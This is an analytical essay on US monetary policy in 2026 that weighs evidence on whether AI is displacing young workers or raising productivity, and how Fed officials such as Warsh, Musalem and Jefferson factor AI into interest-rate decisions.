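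The payroll figure can't resolve the question because a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Even the gap between the forecast and the result could be noise. Averages are more useful. Berger (2026) calculated in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month over the latest three months and that unemployment fell by 0.27 percentage points over six.

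Other data show little movement into or out of jobs. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that October hires equalled 3.4 percent of employment and layoffs only 1 percent, close to a historic low. People with jobs are therefore fairly safe, but graduates looking for their first may struggle.

### Why the economy needs fewer new jobs

Break-even job growth is the number of jobs employers have to add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. Roughly:

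break-even job growth = growth in the workforce × (1 − unemployment rate)

Suppose a town has 10,000 workers and 400 of them are unemployed. If 100 people join the workforce, employers have to add 96 jobs to keep unemployment at 4 percent. If nobody joins, they don't have to add any.

In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, the Federal Reserve economists Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou estimate that the American break-even figure fell from about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 to around zero in late 2025, mainly because of immigration. They calculate that 548,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country than arrived in 2025. The share of people working or looking for work also fell, and they treat most of that fall as a change in the trend. If some people stopped looking because they couldn't find jobs, this method would hide weak demand. Holding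 the share constant gives a break-even figure of about 30,000 a month, which is safer to use when looking for weak demand.

Measured on a consistent basis, the workforce grew by 337,000 over the past year. Official figures appear to show that it shrank by a million, but Berger explains that this is because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January without revising earlier months. Growth of 337,000 a year implies break-even growth of about 27,000 jobs a month. Recent job growth has been a little higher, so it makes sense that unemployment has edged down.

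The break-even figure may soon turn negative. *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026) reports economists' estimates that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the United States than enter it in 2026. Payrolls could then fall for months without any rise in unemployment. Fewer immigrants also means fewer customers, so the same economists expect little effect on inflation. But a central bank that cut rates whenever payrolls fell would add demand to an economy short of workers.

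### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew 6 percent.

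The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The low layoff rate doesn't rule out displacement, because an insurer, for example, can displace junior claims clerks by no longer recruiting them.

AI is a plausible cause partly because the decline in young workers' employment varied with how people used it. Using data on Anthropic's model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly asked Claude to do tasks for them, but found no similar decline where people mostly asked for help doing the tasks themselves.

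There are three main reasons for doubt.

- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations had boomed. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, which leaves 17 to explain.
- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Allowing for this reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. If graduates had trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling, 9 is the better estimate. But AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of its effect.
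- **The sample.** ADP's data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data, and it was not statistically significant.

The sample matters most to a central bank, which sets one rate for the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

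Job losses among young workers in the most exposed occupations could have raised total unemployment only slightly. Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed calculated that if every one of these lost jobs had added to unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. The payroll study implies a similar figure. In that study, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, so many evidently found less exposed work. If this age group holds 7 percent of all jobs, the fall equals about 0.1 percent of total employment.

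### Evidence from whole occupations

*Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment* (Ozkan and Sullivan, 2025), a St. Louis Fed study, compared AI use in different occupations with changes in their unemployment rates between 2022 and 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a correlation of 0.57, which means that differences in AI use statistically account for about a third of the variation in how much unemployment rose. Ozkan and Sullivan thought they might be seeing "the early stages of AI-driven job displacement", according to CFO Dive.

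The pattern was strongest in technology, where firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. A simple correlation can't separate those causes from AI. The payroll study is more convincing on this point because its result for young workers hardly changed when it left out technology firms or computer occupations.

Studies of workers of all ages tend to find little harm. A Chicago Fed study found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose 4.05 percent from 2019 to 2024, while employment in less exposed occupations fell, CFO Dive reported. But that period includes the pandemic boom in exposed jobs, which could hide a later decline, and ends before AI systems could work on long tasks on their own. The think tank EIG (2025) also found no widespread fall in employment, consistent with the payroll data for experienced workers.

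Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe several other studies from 2026. Tucker found in government records that fewer people were entering junior jobs in industries exposed to AI, although part of the decline began before ChatGPT. Hyman and coauthors found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which low national layoff rates could conceal. Lambert and Schindler attributed much of the apparent effect of AI to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. The studies agree more that entry-level hiring is weak than on why.

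### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). With roughly 160 million people on payrolls and a monthly layoff rate of 1 percent, American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a normal month, so companies attribute about 0.3 percent of layoffs to AI.

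The true number could be higher or lower. A firm with falling sales would rather tell investors that it is automating than that it has lost customers. Another may cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI spending caused the job losses but AI isn't doing the work. A firm that fears bad publicity may not mention AI at all. The count also leaves out people firms never hired, who make up most of the displacement in the payroll study.

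### Six ways to tell the difference

Weak demand and displacement can both raise unemployment, but they should affect other parts of the economy differently.

| Evidence | If demand is weak | If AI displaces workers | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacancies | Fall as unemployment rises | Stay high as unemployment rises | High, with low unemployment |
| Job losses | In most industries | Mainly in exposed jobs | Exposed jobs, mainly for the young |
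| Pay | Slows generally | Slows most in exposed jobs | Slow generally |
| Weekly hours | Fall | Change little | Steady |
| Long-term unemployment | Rises generally | Rises among those AI replaced | Steady number, rising share |
| Inflation | Falls | May stay high | Well above target |

US employers had 7.739 million vacancies in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), and 7.1 million people were unemployed. The vacancy rate rose from 4 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent while unemployment drifted down, which usually happens when demand strengthens. Finance and professional services, which are highly exposed to AI, accounted for most of October's increase in vacancies. But hiring fell by 104,000 that month, and there is some evidence that AI leads employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling.

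Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, the most of any industry, but chatbots can't do its physical work, such as cleaning rooms and serving food. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in the year to October. The information industry, which includes software publishing, lost 33,000 in the three months to October, too few to affect national unemployment much. These totals could still hide displacement among young workers if firms are hiring experienced people instead.

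Average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent over the year to November, the slowest growth in more than five years and below inflation. This is the best evidence of weak demand for workers, since employers who are short of staff normally pay more. But the broader measure of pay in the productivity statistics, which includes benefits and bonuses, has grown by more than 4 percent. In the payroll study, base salaries differed little between more and less exposed jobs, but firms are slow to change salaries, and the data exclude bonuses.

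When demand weakens, employers often shorten shifts before they dismiss anyone. The average working week was 34.4 hours in November, the same as in August and slightly longer than a year before. But in October the number of people working part time because they couldn't get full-time work rose by 339,000, and employers' lack of business accounted for all of the increase. If such increases continued for several months, they would be a reason to worry about demand.

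**Time out of work.** The typical unemployed person had been looking for 12.2 weeks in November, the longest in five years, and 28 percent had been looking for at least 27 weeks. Berger shows why these figures are misleading. Suppose 60 people have been unemployed for a short time and 40 for a long time. If 20 of the short-term unemployed find work, the long-term share rises from 40 to 50 percent, although nobody is worse off. Similarly, over the past year short-term unemployment fell while longer-term unemployment barely changed. Some people may be unable to find work because AI has replaced their skills, but their number isn't growing.

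Weak demand should lower inflation, but inflation is still well above target. Tariffs and oil make this test less reliable because they could keep prices rising even if demand were weak. However, vacancies are high and private demand is growing quickly, so a general shortage of demand is unlikely.

### When higher rates and AI reduce the same hiring

The FOMC doesn't yet need to know exactly how much unemployment comes from displacement and how much from weak demand. Unemployment is 0.4 points below the Congressional Budget Office's 4.4 percent estimate of its longer-run rate, so the version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment gives a policy rate 0.4 points higher than if the two were equal. If AI had raised the longer-run unemployment rate by 0.1 points, the rule would give a policy rate another 0.1 points higher. The distinction would matter much more if unemployment rose to 5 or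 6 percent.

It would also be harder to make, because higher interest rates and AI can both reduce hiring of the same people. Suppose an accounting firm normally recruits ten graduates a year. Higher rates mean that its clients buy fewer companies and need fewer audits, so it has work for eight. AI can now do the work of another two, so the firm hires six. National statistics show only that it hired four fewer people. If a rate cut brought back all the lost business, the firm would still hire only eight.

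The timing makes AI displacement and weak demand easy to confuse. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and raised them again in September 2026 while firms were adopting AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that high interest rates and inflation might be making employers cautious. Any general slowdown in hiring also hurts first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs.

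Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate displacement from weak demand by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI stayed at 18 points. Their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. The more persuasive evidence is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and as they fell. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, so late entry into work after college can't fully explain it.

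Data from after the September 2026 rate increase offer another way to distinguish displacement from weak demand. Interest-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. If higher rates are the main cause, hiring should weaken there first, whereas displacement should mainly affect junior office jobs. Construction added 8,000 jobs in November, although data-centre building may be supporting hiring.

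A central bank can follow construction jobs every month, but it can't easily do the same for junior office jobs. The monthly household survey includes too few young people in each occupation to give reliable results, so the clearest early evidence of displacement comes from one payroll company's data on its clients. Even good data on past hiring wouldn't show how many jobs a rate cut could restore. An accounting firm, for example, might have turned to AI only because it had stopped recruiting when business was slow. Once it has learned to manage with fewer graduates, it may not hire more when business recovers.

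## The judgement of policymakers and economists

Most Federal Reserve officials who discussed AI in 2026 thought that it was adding to demand and might lower inflation later. Before he became chairman in May, Kevin Warsh argued that AI would hold inflation down and so allow lower interest rates. Four months later he voted with the rest of the FOMC to raise them.

Having many of these opinions adds less evidence than it might seem, because officials read the same statistics and staff forecasts. Votes show what officials were prepared to do but rarely why. Officials give their reasons in speeches, but they aren't committed to acting on them.

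### Warsh's case for lower rates

As President Trump's nominee for Fed chair, Warsh compared AI to the internet boom in February 2026. He expected higher productivity to contain inflation while interest rates kept falling, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported him.

Warsh's argument depends on AI raising supply more than demand. David Doyle, head of economics at the financial group Macquarie, noticed that Warsh described large gains in supply but "more limited demand side impacts" at his confirmation hearing. Output would then fall below potential, and inflation would slow. In InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’*, Doyle objects that higher productivity and profits have in the past set off a surge in investment, which raised the neutral rate.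 He also says strong demand from AI firms was already pushing up technology prices.

To show how much this matters, the table applies the Taylor rule to illustrative numbers for each view, assuming that AI raises potential output by 1 percent.

| Change, in percentage points | Demand stays the same | Demand keeps pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r* | 0 | +0.5 |
| Inflation | −0.5 | 0 |
| Output gap | −1 | 0 |
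| Policy rate | −1.25 | +0.5 |

So far the American data favour Doyle, since private demand has grown quickly and inflation has not fallen.

Warsh remained optimistic about AI after taking office. In July, he told a conference in Portugal, "We are in the first or second inning of this revolution," according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely ‘big winner’ in AI race* (2026). FedScoop reported that he told members of the House of Representatives to expect more work and higher pay if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies. But if most of the gains are still to come and people know it, Goolsbee's argument about expected surges supports higher rates for now.

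### Separating AI's future from the current decision

On August 28, at the Kansas City Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Warsh divided the subject in two. One part consisted of long-run questions: whether and when AI will cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, whether it will complement workers or compete with them, and whether the profits will stay with chipmakers and AI companies or reach other businesses and consumers. He had asked a task force to study these questions, and said its recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions.

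He set a different test for those decisions. Officials had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving to 2 percent "clearly and at sufficient speed". Otherwise, he said, they had work to do.

The test is practical because the FOMC can apply it without first agreeing on the productivity trend or r*. It also stops officials from using a hopeful forecast to excuse inflation that is already too high. But the FOMC can't ignore AI in current decisions. Data-centre spending is part of today's demand, and Warsh included it in his assessment of the economy. Whether inflation is falling fast enough also depends on how much firms can produce, and he acknowledged that officials can only infer this.

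He was not reassured by moderate wage growth, because wages have not reliably predicted inflation for a very long time. That removes one argument for patience, which is that slow growth in unit labour costs will bring inflation down.

Warsh also refused to commit to a Taylor rule or to say in advance where rates would go. He thinks such guidance makes officials slow to change course and encourages investors to watch the Fed instead of the economy. His votes are therefore better evidence than his speeches of how he weighs the productivity gains AI may bring against inflation.

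### A unanimous rise and a split decision to wait

The FOMC raised its rate by a quarter point on September 16, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, its first increase since 2023. The vote was unanimous, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*. Warsh told reporters that inflation had not met the standard he set in August. President Trump had threatened to halt trade with some countries unless the Fed lowered rates, so by voting for the increase, Warsh acted against the wishes of the president who nominated him.

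Of the 18 officials who submitted projections, 12 expected one more rate increase in 2026, and another four thought two would probably be justified. The median official expected inflation of 3.7 percent in 2026 and 2.3 percent in 2027, and expected the policy rate to stay unchanged throughout 2027 after one more increase.

If the Fed raised its rate once more and then held it steady, policy would still tighten as inflation fell. The middle of the Fed's range would be about 4.1 percent, and the real policy rate would rise from about 0.4 percent to 1.8 percent. If r* is near 1 percent, policy would go from somewhat loose to somewhat tight. But these figures rely on medians of separate forecasts, so no single official necessarily held this combination of views. The medians also don't show how much of the expected fall in inflation officials attributed to AI rather than to the fading of oil and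 tariff shocks.

The FOMC held its rate on October 28 by a vote of 10 to 2. Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point rise. The committee said in its statement that more information would help it decide what was needed to bring inflation back to target (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). Previews of the meeting had listed Hammack, but not Cook, among the most likely dissenters.

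Cook's vote is consistent with her warning in February that rate cuts might not cure unemployment caused by AI, but it isn't evidence that AI was her reason. With unemployment near 4 percent and inflation well above target, an official with no view on AI could have voted the same way.

The majority's decision looks more like a disagreement about timing than a bet on productivity. After October's inflation figures, many officials signalled support for further increases. According to *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026), by November 19 the Fed was expected to raise its rate by another quarter point at its December 8 and 9 meeting.

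### Outside advice and Warsh's scenarios

Three people lead the Federal Reserve's productivity and jobs task force: Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive (*Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). They know the technology well, but all three have ties to businesses that profit when people believe in AI.

Andreessen told a Fed conference in San Francisco on November 16 that both optimists and pessimists would be disappointed by AI's economic effects. He said innovation quickly raises productivity and lowers prices in industries such as technology and media, but regulation and weak competition prevent rapid change in health care, education and housing. That would limit both productivity gains and job losses. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) describes this argument as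 a preview of his contribution to the task force's report.

If he is right, the case for lower rates is weaker. Investors would still pay for data centres and shareholders would still spend their gains, but much of the extra capacity would never arrive. The economy would resemble the St. Louis Fed simulation in which good news about productivity turns out to be false.

Executives at the conference were more optimistic. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent. That would be a large gain, but in only one department. If developing features made up 10 percent of a firm's costs, an 80 percent cut would lower its total costs by 8 percent.

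The head of Providence, a non-profit health system, said AI tools that write up appointments save some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This counts against Andreessen's claim that health care resists change, but the time saved may not show up in productivity statistics. Output rises if a doctor uses the time to see more patients, but if she used to write her notes at home in unrecorded hours, her life can be much better without any change in measured productivity.

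Warsh opened the conference with three scenarios from the Fed's staff, which he called illustrations, not forecasts. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes the first two. In the best one, workers and owners share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment. In the other, growth is also strong, but automation and labour-market frictions push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.

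That second scenario leaves open how much of the extra unemployment a rate cut could cure.

In the third scenario, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more. The Fed would then have a reason to cut rates, though not the one Warsh gave as a nominee. He also warned that people could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026).

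Warsh spent more time on AI's dangers in this speech than in earlier ones, but he did not mention inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, contrasts this with the comments of several of Warsh's colleagues, who had said the week before that data-centre construction was pushing up prices. This omission matters because the case most relevant to the present decision is a boom that raises prices before it raises capacity. The speech shows that Warsh takes more of the risks seriously than he once seemed to, but it does not show that he has accepted his colleagues' view of inflation.

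### Restraining demand now and easing later

Alberto Musalem, the St. Louis Fed president, has set out the fullest case against cutting rates in anticipation of AI. He expects the technology to bring large gains for businesses and households. But in May he said the evidence of a lasting rise in national productivity growth was inconclusive, while the extra demand for electricity, chips and data centres was already visible. Since inflation was above target and the labour market was stable, he thought it risky to rely on future productivity gains to bring inflation down.

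Musalem would restrain demand now and lower the rate if higher productivity then reduces inflation. He thinks accepting more inflation in the meantime could leave it higher later too, whether or not the productivity gains arrive, because people might stop believing that the Fed will meet its target. He said longer-term inflation expectations were already creeping up, whereas Warsh judged in August that they were well anchored. If Musalem is right, the Fed has less time to find out whether AI will help reduce inflation.

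Musalem gave two versions of the evidence that would change his mind. The first is that higher productivity growth is already pushing inflation down to target, and the second is that it is clearly likely to ease inflation. The second is the better test because oil prices or tariffs could hide AI's effect on inflation.

He also thought that policy needed stronger evidence than his staff's estimate of a 25 percent chance that productivity was in a high-growth period. But if a real surge would lower the right policy rate by one percentage point, and mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, a 25 percent chance of a surge lowers the best rate by about a quarter of a point. That might justify a slightly smaller increase, but not a cut. With inflation already too high, setting rates too low is more harmful than setting them too high, so the adjustment should be smaller still.

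Vice Chair Philip Jefferson took a similar view of current conditions. On November 19 he said that the AI buildout was raising demand and inflation, and that better productivity could lower prices only "in the future", Schneider reported. He did not say when the gains would come or discuss his interest-rate outlook. A few days earlier he had repeated that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates, even if inflation fell. Governor Michael Barr had also warned of similar pressures earlier in the year, according to InvestmentNews.

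Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, put more weight on detecting AI's effects early. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026) called AI's effect on productivity uncertain and noted that economic transformations take time. She wanted the Fed to look for signs in business as well as in the data. Her approach, close to Greenspan's in 1996, favours neither higher nor lower rates but makes a late response in either direction less likely.

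Neither Daly nor Musalem has a vote on the FOMC in 2026, so their speeches can't show how many votes a policy would get.

### The cost of waiting for proof

The best reply to Musalem is that proof of faster productivity growth comes too late to guide interest rates. In the 1990s, the statistics did not clearly show the faster growth until about two years after it began. If the Fed had required such proof in 1996, it would probably have raised rates and kept some people out of work unnecessarily.

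If potential output is 2 percent higher than the Fed believes, and the Fed holds spending down to its own estimate, an economy that could produce $30 trillion of goods and services a year loses about $600 billion of output each year. This mostly hurts the people firms hire last, some of whom may never get the experience they would have gained. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026) makes the political version of this case, arguing that outdated assumptions about how fast the country can grow should not govern its economy.

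New York Fed president John Williams provided some theoretical support at the same conference in Iceland where Musalem spoke, on the same day in May. *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (2026) discusses how hard it is to recognise a change in the productivity trend. According to Reuters, Williams said that people are slow to change their expectations, so the economy will probably behave at first as if the increase in productivity growth were temporary. In the standard model, a temporary gain lowers costs without increasing spending much, so the right interest rate could be lower early in a surge, as Warsh once argued. This fits an economy in which few people see the surge coming, but investors in AI have been quick to raise their expectations.

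High rates might also delay the surge by discouraging firms from adopting AI. The St. Louis Fed simulations described earlier could not test this because they took the path of productivity as given. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) uses a model in which firms decide how much to invest. In that model, adoption follows the productivity J-curve, and the spending it requires raises inflation immediately.

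They then compared a central bank that follows its usual Taylor rule with one that fights inflation much harder. The tougher policy reduced the early boom in output and hours worked but had little effect on how quickly firms adopted the technology. The same was true when the technology replaced workers instead of making all production more efficient.

Lending by large American banks is consistent with this. From early 2023, credit commitments for investment grew about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for other borrowers at the same bank, although their loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. These firms evidently kept borrowing as credit became more expensive, but they might have borrowed even more at lower rates. A small accounting firm that has to reorganise its office around AI may also be more sensitive to the cost of a loan than a maker of servers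 or power equipment with a full order book.

The model addresses only half of the objection. If tighter policy doesn't slow adoption, the country still gets the new technology on time, but people work fewer hours in the meantime. That loss is worthwhile only if the extra work would have caused harmful inflation. In 1996 inflation was low and the danger was mostly hypothetical. With inflation now at 3.8 percent, the Fed has a much better reason to accept the loss. A quarter-point increase from a real policy rate near zero is also unlikely to end an expansion by itself.

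### What surveys of economists add

Academic economists doubted Warsh's thesis before he took office. In February 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled 45 economists on how AI would affect inflation and r* over the next two years. Most expected little effect on either.

If AI had a small effect, such as lowering inflation by 0.2 percentage points and leaving r* unchanged, the Taylor rule would give a policy rate 0.3 points lower, or about one ordinary rate cut. The poll therefore gives little support for either large cuts based on AI or large increases based on a higher r*.

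The two-year horizon is short for a technology that firms may need many years to absorb, so the result is weak evidence about interest rates in the 2030s. The economists also answered before most of the year's increases in technology prices. The Clark Center polls a chosen panel of prominent academics, who are not a random sample of economists and may have no special knowledge of AI. Their agreement is useful mainly for checking a chairman's or an investor's more dramatic view against what well-informed people outside the Fed considered likely.

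For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about growth over a longer period. Participants forecast American growth overall and under different assumptions about how quickly AI would advance. The typical economist expected growth to stay fairly close to its recent pace. Economists expected faster growth if AI advanced rapidly, but far below the 30 percent a year that some researchers discuss.

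The separate forecasts for rapid progress are more useful to a central bank than the overall ones. Suppose an economist sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress with growth of 4 percent a year, and otherwise expects 2 percent. Her average forecast is 2.4 percent, which she doesn't expect in either case. If r* rises by half a point for each extra point of growth, a bank that planned only for the average would prepare for r* to rise by 0.2 points, while rapid progress would raise it by a full point.

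Growth forecasts leave out when households will start to spend the gains, which matters more for interest rates now than the growth itself. Forecasters' experience is little help in judging these forecasts, because nobody has a record of predicting the effects of technology this capable.

### Central banks in other countries

Central banks elsewhere face less pressure to decide, because the AI investment boom is largest in the United States. *AI Paradox*, the Bank of Canada paper, recommends "measured flexibility". In practice, a central bank that sees many firms adopting AI but little improvement in national productivity should revise its estimates of potential output as evidence arrives, without promising lower rates in advance. But the phrase does not specify how much evidence is enough, so two officials could both accept it and vote differently.

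Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, said in October that AI was still a long way from raising the neutral rate (Bentzien, 2026, *Lane*). This is consistent with the view of Jefferson, who expects the neutral rate to rise only if AI permanently raises productivity growth. It means that the ECB has no reason yet to keep its policy rate higher because of AI.

At the Bank of England, the Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate to meet an inflation target, while the Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers in the financial system. In October 2025 the Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. A central bank organised this way can respond to a risky boom with rules for lenders and use the interest rate to control inflation. This arrangement is less useful if the boom also raises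 spending, because the rate-setters then have to respond to it too.

Sweden's Riksbank differs most from Warsh in regularly publishing a forecast of its own policy rate. If its officials came to believe that AI would lower inflation or raise r*, the public could see how much this had changed the expected path of rates. Warsh objects that such forecasts become commitments that officials hesitate to break, which is a real danger when the productivity trend is so uncertain. But without a published path, households and investors have to guess whether a Fed chairman who is optimistic about AI is counting on it to bring inflation down.
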